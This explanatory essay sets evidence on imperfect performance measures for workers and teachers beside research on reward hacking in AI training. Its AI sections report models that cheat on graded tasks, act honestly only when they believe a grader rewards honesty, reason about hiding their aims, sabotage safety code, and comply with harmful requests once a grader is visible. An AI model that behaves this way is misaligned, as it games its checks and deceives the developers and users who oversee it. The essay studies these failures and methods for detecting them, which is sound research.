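The late checkpoint was also more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which is a problem for judging models by their behaviour in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs on a December benchmark, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), but a reward-seeker would also cheat rarely if it believed that the grader punished cheating.

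The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. In December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same method did not find the effect in Olmo 3, using published copies of the model from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many revisions to get the method to work, had warned that a null result on a new model could also mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

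The experiment also doesn't settle why a model follows its grader. As OpenAI explains, a model might value the grader's approval for itself or seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to its own values. The difference would matter once nobody was grading, because the second kind of model could then act on its other goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says of the o3 checkpoint at the end of this training that "we can't tell what it is".

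### How training could select for reward-seeking

Turner's picture of training, in which reward strengthens whatever came before it, is compatible with reward-seeking if thoughts about the grader often come before a high score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

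Here *z* records whether an answer has some trait, *w* is how strongly training multiplies that answer's probability, and the bars mark averages. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and that 60 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones include a remark about what the grader will check. If one step of training makes each right answer 1.2 times as likely relative to each wrong one, the share of answers with the remark rises from 50 to 50.9 per cent. If training continues until every answer is right, the share reaches 60 per cent, even if the remark never helped. In a small simulation, the equation closely tracked traits that rose or fell with reward, even though the reward function ignored them. A trait could not spread if no answer showed it.

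A habit of working out what the grader wants may also help directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare.

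A simplified example shows why. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of training, and each round that rewards a habit multiplies its odds by 1.01. The habit of studying the grader starts out 1,000 times rarer than a habit that suits one kind of task. With only one kind of task, both grow equally and the specialised habit keeps its lead. With ten kinds, each specialised habit is rewarded in only 100 rounds and grows 2.7-fold. Studying the grader is rewarded in all 1,000 rounds, so it grows about 21,000-fold and overtakes the specialised habits.

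Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model seeking reward only to serve a hidden long-term goal would need an extra step of reasoning that is never needed in training. That step might therefore disappear, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake. This argument about what training favours has little direct evidence so far.

### Misconduct beyond the tests

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues took a model that had learned only to predict text, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. In half of its answers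 to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When it worked on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs.

Ordinary safety training on chat-like questions made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks where it used tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct mostly disappeared. The harm therefore seems to come partly from what cheating implies about the kind of agent that does it. This idea also fits a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and others, in which training a model to write insecure code made it recommend theft and praise Hitler.

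Researchers have since reproduced some of this on open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found wider misconduct in several settings, including with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The amount of misconduct depended on the set-up, and in one comparison it was more common where the model reasoned in writing about the cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four artificial environments and found that some learned shortcuts spread through later training or became harder to remove. In some cases the model's normal score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer could not have detected the problem from that score alone.

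A later Anthropic study, by Qi and others, found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find and called it Hacker Opus. It cheated freely on graded tasks. It refused harmful requests unrelated to grading, such as help with a terrorist plot or a suggestion that it escape to the internet, as reliably as the ordinary version did. But it complied with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

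The two Anthropic studies used different models and training tasks, so they don't show which difference kept the misconduct contained. Still, Hacker Opus looks less like a model that has turned bad in general than like Højmark's late checkpoint, whose honesty also depended on what it believed a grader wanted.

### People and models compared

The comparison between people and models holds best for behaviour that depends on context. A salesperson may be pushy on commission and scrupulous with friends, and Hacker Opus behaved very differently with and without a grader. Researchers can test both by changing what the score rewards and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. The test is far cleaner on a model, because researchers can give two copies of the same model opposite beliefs, whereas Choi, Hecht and Tayler had to compare different people.

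The analogy between workers and models fails because they have different reasons to pursue a high score. Pay buys food and status, which people want whether or not an employer measures them, so chasing a bonus needs no special explanation. A model can't exchange reward for anything, so if it pursues reward, either training has made it do so or it has some further goal that a high score protects. Value capture also replaces values that a person already had and may later want back. A model's tendencies come from training in the first place, and when it follows the grader, the harm falls mainly on its developers and users.

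Paying managers on several measures of one strategy reminded them that none of the measures was the strategy, but this remedy may not carry over to AI training. Training a model on a wider range of graded tasks is predicted to make it more attentive to graders, because the grader is the one thing the tasks have in common. Scoring each task on several measures would be closer to what worked for managers, but a model that has learned to look for whatever is being scored can look for all of them.

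People can also pass their own confusion between means and ends on to a model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. A rater who likes citations because they usually accompany accurate answers may start to reward citations for their own sake. The model then trains on a score in which the rater has already substituted citations for accuracy.

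## How imperfect measures can still be used

A measure that leaves things out or encourages gaming can still do more good than harm. The best-known evidence comes from Safelite, the American windscreen company that Gibbons mentions. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to a payment of about $20 for each windscreen. Installers whose piece-rate pay averaged less than about $11 an hour over a week were paid that hourly rate instead.

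Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, analysed records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. Output per installer rose by about 36 per cent after adjusting for the month and year, which matter because bad weather breaks windscreens. The same installer fitted about 20 per cent more windscreens after the switch than before, so harder or faster work explains about five-ninths of the gain. The rest came from a changed workforce, as productive installers became less likely to leave and the new pay attracted able recruits. (Both percentages are differences in logarithms. Exact conversion gives 43 and 22 per cent.)

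The gain grew during an installer's first year on piece rates, so novelty does not explain it. New managers had also made other changes at Safelite, and adjusting for month and year removes the effect of those changes only if they affected all installers alike. Installers kept about half of the gain from their own extra work as higher pay, and the company's average pay per windscreen fell from about $44 to $35.

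Piece rates reward haste, so Safelite made installers bear the cost of bad work. An installer who broke a windscreen had to refit it unpaid and buy the replacement glass before taking any more paid jobs. Suppose rushing lets an installer fit five windscreens a day instead of four, for an extra $20, but makes each one 5 percentage points more likely to break. That adds one more broken windscreen every four days. If each costs the installer $100 in glass and $20 in lost time, rushing costs an average of $30 a day, more than the $20 it earns. Under another version, a randomly chosen colleague at the same shop did the repair unpaid, so colleagues pressed careless installers to improve or resign.

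This safeguard works because a badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon and the company knows who fitted it. Firms that keep hourly wages may gain more from better quality or cheaper monitoring than they lose in output, so Lazear does not conclude that piece rates are good in general.

### Testing a score against later life

When the outcome a proxy stands for takes years to appear, an employer can check whether the proxy predicts it. Economists have done this for teachers with a measure called value-added. They predict each pupil's test score from earlier scores and family background, and credit the teacher with the average amount by which the class's actual scores exceed the predicted ones.

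Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked the school records of about one million children in a large American city to later tax records. They mainly compared pupils with similar earlier scores and backgrounds whose teachers differed in value-added. Having a teacher one standard deviation higher in value-added for a single year raised the share of pupils at college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37 per cent, and raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3 per cent.

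That comparison could mislead if ambitious parents sought out the better teachers, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at what happened when teachers moved. If a strong teacher leaves a school, the next year's class should do worse than the one before. This method gave an effect on college attendance of 0.86 points, almost the same as the first comparison, but its estimates for earnings were too imprecise to be useful. The earnings figure therefore depends on the first comparison, with indirect support from the second.

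Teachers' effects on test scores faded quickly in later school years, but their effects on adult earnings were as large as the initial score gains would predict. Anyone judging the proxy by a follow-up test two years later would have wrongly concluded that it captured nothing lasting.

Test scores also miss much of what teachers do. In *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, Jackson (2019) studied about 574,000 ninth-graders in North Carolina, most of them 14 or 15 years old. He built an index of behaviour from absences, suspensions, course grades and whether a pupil moved up a year on time. He then estimated each teacher's effect on the index, using results from other years to avoid bias. A teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased a pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 1.46 points for a teacher one standard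 deviation better at improving behaviour.

Teachers' skill at raising test scores is only weakly related to their skill at improving behaviour. Among the third of teachers who did least for behaviour, nearly 40 per cent were above average at raising test scores. A school that dismissed teachers based on test scores alone would therefore lose some of those who do most for graduation. Teachers' effects on test scores can still predict students' later success, even if they capture only a small part of it.

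### Whether the link survives high stakes

Most of Chetty and colleagues' data predate No Child Left Behind, the 2001 law that attached sanctions to schools' test results. A Fordham Institute review describes the objection that teachers may since have concentrated on the test and neglected other skills, but notes that the long-term effects could also have grown. Chetty and colleagues accept that their case for using value-added holds only if its link with later outcomes does not weaken much once schools use it to evaluate teachers.

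Texas offers a partial test. From 1993 it rated schools by their pass rates, with published results and possible closure for the worst. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, compared successive year groups at the same school, some of which faced more pressure than others because the required pass rates rose over time. Pupils who had already failed an eighth-grade exam were affected most, and Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* gives the figures for them:

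| Pressure on the school | Change in share earning a bachelor's degree | Change in yearly earnings at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid the lowest rating | +1.3 points | About +$300 |
| To reach a higher rating | −0.7 points | −$748 |

Schools trying to avoid the lowest rating had about 93 pupils in each year group who had failed the eighth-grade maths exam, and could only escape the rating by teaching many of them more maths. Schools aiming for the higher rating had about 18, so reclassifying a few pupils as needing special education, which removed their scores from the count, could be enough to reach it. Low-scoring pupils at these schools were more than twice as likely as those elsewhere to be reclassified, and they went on to take less maths. The same kind of score therefore helped pupils at schools that could not easily game it, but harmed pupils at schools that could.

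Evidence on teachers' own pay is more encouraging. *Teachers' Pay for Performance in the Long-Run* followed pupils whose high-school teachers took part in a performance-pay experiment. By their late twenties, the pupils had a quarter of a year more university education, and although they had earned less while studying, they now earned more. In *The Long Run Effects of a Comprehensive Teacher Performance Pay Program*, Cohodes, Eren and Ozturk (2023) estimated the effects of TAP, an American scheme, using the different dates at which schools joined it. According to FutureEd, pupils in TAP schools were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to be in school at grade 12 and 1.4 points less likely to be arrested for a felony.

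TAP combines bonuses with classroom observation and feedback, so the study cannot isolate the effect of pay. These studies also measure whether a scheme helped pupils, not whether a teacher's score still predicts her pupils' earnings as well as it did before her pay depended on it.

### Trusting the score less

Employers can weaken a bonus, and AI developers can keep a trained policy close to its starting point. Both limit the harm a faulty measure can do, but they also give up gains. An hourly wage protected Safelite from hasty work, but the company gave up a large amount of output.

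*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proposes a method that is meant to be cautious about a reward model's scores while still using the accurate information in them. It assumes that the true rewards of the possible answers may differ from the scores by a total of up to δ. The standard cautious method picks the policy with the best worst-case result. The paper's method instead picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the gap between a policy's result and the result of the best policy for the same true rewards.

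Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.5, and δ is 1. The standard method assumes that the error will fall on whichever answer the policy uses most, so it gives each answer half the time and ignores the scores. The regret method gives A 75 per cent of the time. If A's true reward is a point higher than its score, the best choice would earn 2 and the policy earns 1.625. If B's is a point higher, the best choice would earn 1.5 and the policy earns 1.125. The regret is 0.375 either way. With two answers, the general rule is:

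$$P(A) = \min\left\{1,\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{2\delta}\right\}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and A is the answer with the higher score. A small δ means trusting the scores completely, and a very large δ means ignoring them.

In the experiments, the best version of the method, which also adjusted its caution during training, reached a peak gold reward of 1.43. Ordinary GRPO reached 1.27, an older training method called PPO reached 1.20, and the standard cautious method reached only 0.79, so too much caution was worse than none. The result still depends on a gold reward model, and a developer outside the laboratory has to choose δ without knowing how wrong the scores are.

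### Using several measures

Adding a measure of behaviour to test scores gives teachers credit for work that either measure alone would miss, but someone has to choose how much weight each gets. *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, also based on North Carolina data, found that teachers' effects on test scores are associated with their pupils' later college attendance but not with later arrests. Teachers who reduce suspensions and improve school attendance also reduce arrests. A school system that puts more weight on test scores therefore gives less priority to keeping pupils out of trouble, even if it doesn't intend to.

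Firms do not always use the extra measures they collect. *Performance Measure Congruity* describes a field study of a large financial company whose scorecard was designed to balance financial and other results. The company still put most of the weight on the financial ones.

In AI training, developers can use several reward models, called an ensemble, to score the same answer. Suppose three models score one answer at 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and a strange answer at 5.0, 1.2 and 0.7. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.3 against 2.0, but its scores vary much more, which suggests that at least one model is unreliable. A developer who uses the lowest score instead of the average will give the first answer the higher reward, 1.9 against 0.7.

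*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the reward when an ensemble's value estimates disagree or when human annotators would differ. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in small grid worlds and remained effective in simulated robot control. The annotators were also simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work for language models trained on real people's choices.

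Singha's method assumes that errors show up as disagreement. If all three reward models learned from raters who like long answers, all three will score a padded answer too highly, so their scores won't reveal the error. Ensembles therefore help most against errors caused by too little data, and much less against a bias the raters share. They also cost more, since a developer has to train and run every model.

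### Judgement beside the measure

Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised. Some mechanics misled customers into buying unnecessary repairs, and California officials prepared to close the repair business in the state before Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) contrasts such cases with Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment that paid by the piece but added a bonus based on managers' opinions of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. In a typical year, the bonus made up half of a worker's pay.

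A manager's opinion can cover what a count leaves out, but a worker can't prove in court that the opinion was wrong. A bonus based on that opinion therefore depends on the firm's promise, which the firm will keep only if its reputation is worth more than the money it would save by breaking it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) show that a good formal measure can make such a bonus unworkable.

Suppose a successful year is worth £1,000 to a firm, and the worker's effort determines the chance of success. The effort costs the worker £1,000 times the square of that chance. If the firm promises a £1,000 bonus for success, the worker puts in enough effort to have a one-half chance of succeeding. The expected value is then £500 and the effort costs £250, leaving a surplus of £250. A lower salary offsets the large bonus. If the firm breaks its promise, it saves £1,000 once, but from then on workers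 trust only bonuses tied to the formal measure.

Suppose a firm produces a surplus of £250 a year if workers trust it to pay a promised bonus, and £125 if it relies on the formal measure alone. Its reputation is then worth £125 a year, or about £1,040 today at an interest rate of 12 per cent, so the firm keeps its word. If the formal measure improves and would produce £200 on its own, the firm's reputation is worth only £50 a year, or about £420 today. Workers then know that the firm would be better off not paying the bonus. No smaller bonus solves the problem in this example, even alongside the formal measure, so the improvement in the measure reduces the surplus from £250 to £200.

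Improving a formal measure can also strengthen a firm's reason to keep its promises. This happens when the measure is so poor that the firm couldn't operate on it alone, because improving it then makes the continuing relationship more valuable.

An AI developer needs no reputation with the model it trains, but expert judgement is slow, and once it becomes the reward signal it is another proxy the model can exploit. Judgement can still serve as a separate check before release, but only if it can overrule the metrics. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

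### Changing the measure over time

Optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually does harm, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people replace the proxy at regular intervals to reflect what has since become scarce. They prove that, in their model, this can produce lasting gains even if the system pursues each proxy in the least helpful way.

Their example is a recommendation system that starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. Suppose the designers first set a proxy of revenue plus diversity and forbid the system to change anything else. The system does best by bringing both to 5, which raises the total to 18. If the next proxy is engagement quality plus well-being under the same rule, those also move to 5, and the total reaches 20, the highest possible. A permanent proxy of revenue plus engagement quality instead lowers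 the total to 14.14.

The designers have to measure each quality when its turn comes, including well-being, the hardest to measure. They also need to notice what has become scarce before the system does much damage. Staff at the American job-training centres found new ways to raise each revised measure, so each change helped only for a while. Frequent changes also make results from different years harder to compare.

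Teachers could raise their pupils' behaviour scores by inflating grades or not reporting misconduct. To make this harder, Jackson proposes rewarding teachers for how their pupils behave the following year, when other teachers keep the records.

### Checking a random sample

Carefully checking everything is too expensive, but checking a random sample can show how inaccurate a cheaper measure has become. If experts examine 500 of a model's 100,000 coding runs, chosen at random, and find cheating in 10 per cent, the true rate is probably within about 3 percentage points of that. Checking 500 of a million runs would give about the same precision, because precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample.

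People can also correct an automatic judge by checking a sample of its decisions. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. If people had checked a random 100 of the 240 projects, they would on average have passed about a dozen fewer than the judge, enough to reveal that it was too lenient.

Rare faults are much harder to find. If a model cheats once in 1,000 runs, a random sample of 500 runs will miss the cheating 61 per cent of the time. Checkers also need enough time and skill, since people given three minutes for each answer often approved wrong ones.

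Checks can also improve the work itself. Jackson and Schneider (2013) analysed an experiment in which a car-repair firm gave its mechanics detailed checklists and monitored whether they used them. Revenue was 20 per cent higher, about as much as the firm would have gained from a 10 per cent increase in commission. Revenue is a doubtful measure of good repairs, as Sears discovered, so some of the gain may not have benefited customers.

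Workers and models should not be able to tell which pieces of work will be checked. The nursing homes that improved for an inspection lost most of the improvement as soon as the inspection ended. A model that behaves well only when it expects a grader would pass any audit it could recognise. If a developer also trains the model on the audit results, the audit becomes part of the reward signal and needs its own independent check.

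### What it costs to measure nothing

An employer who drops a flawed measure still has to decide whom to hire, promote and pay, and usually relies on somebody's opinion. *Objective versus Subjective Performance Indicators in Incentive Contracts* cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of companies based bonuses partly on subjective assessments. Supervisors can favour friends, or rate everybody highly to avoid arguments. The lower pay of non-white workers on the home-services platform came from customers' opinions, and researchers could detect it only because the platform had recorded the ratings. Unrecorded opinions may be just as biased, but nobody would be able to show it.

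AI developers face a similar choice between imperfect measures. In a 2022 OpenAI experiment, which Wang and colleagues cite in their paper on regret, raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback to one with 175 billion without such training. The raters' approval is itself a proxy, so the comparison may overstate the gain in correct and useful answers. But the larger model had learned only to predict text, and success at that is a poor measure of what people want.

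Schools without value-added scores tend to choose teachers by their credentials. Jackson found that teachers' experience, certification, licences, exam scores and the selectivity of their colleges predicted how much they would raise test scores. None of these was significantly related to a teacher's effect on behaviour, which better predicted whether pupils would graduate.
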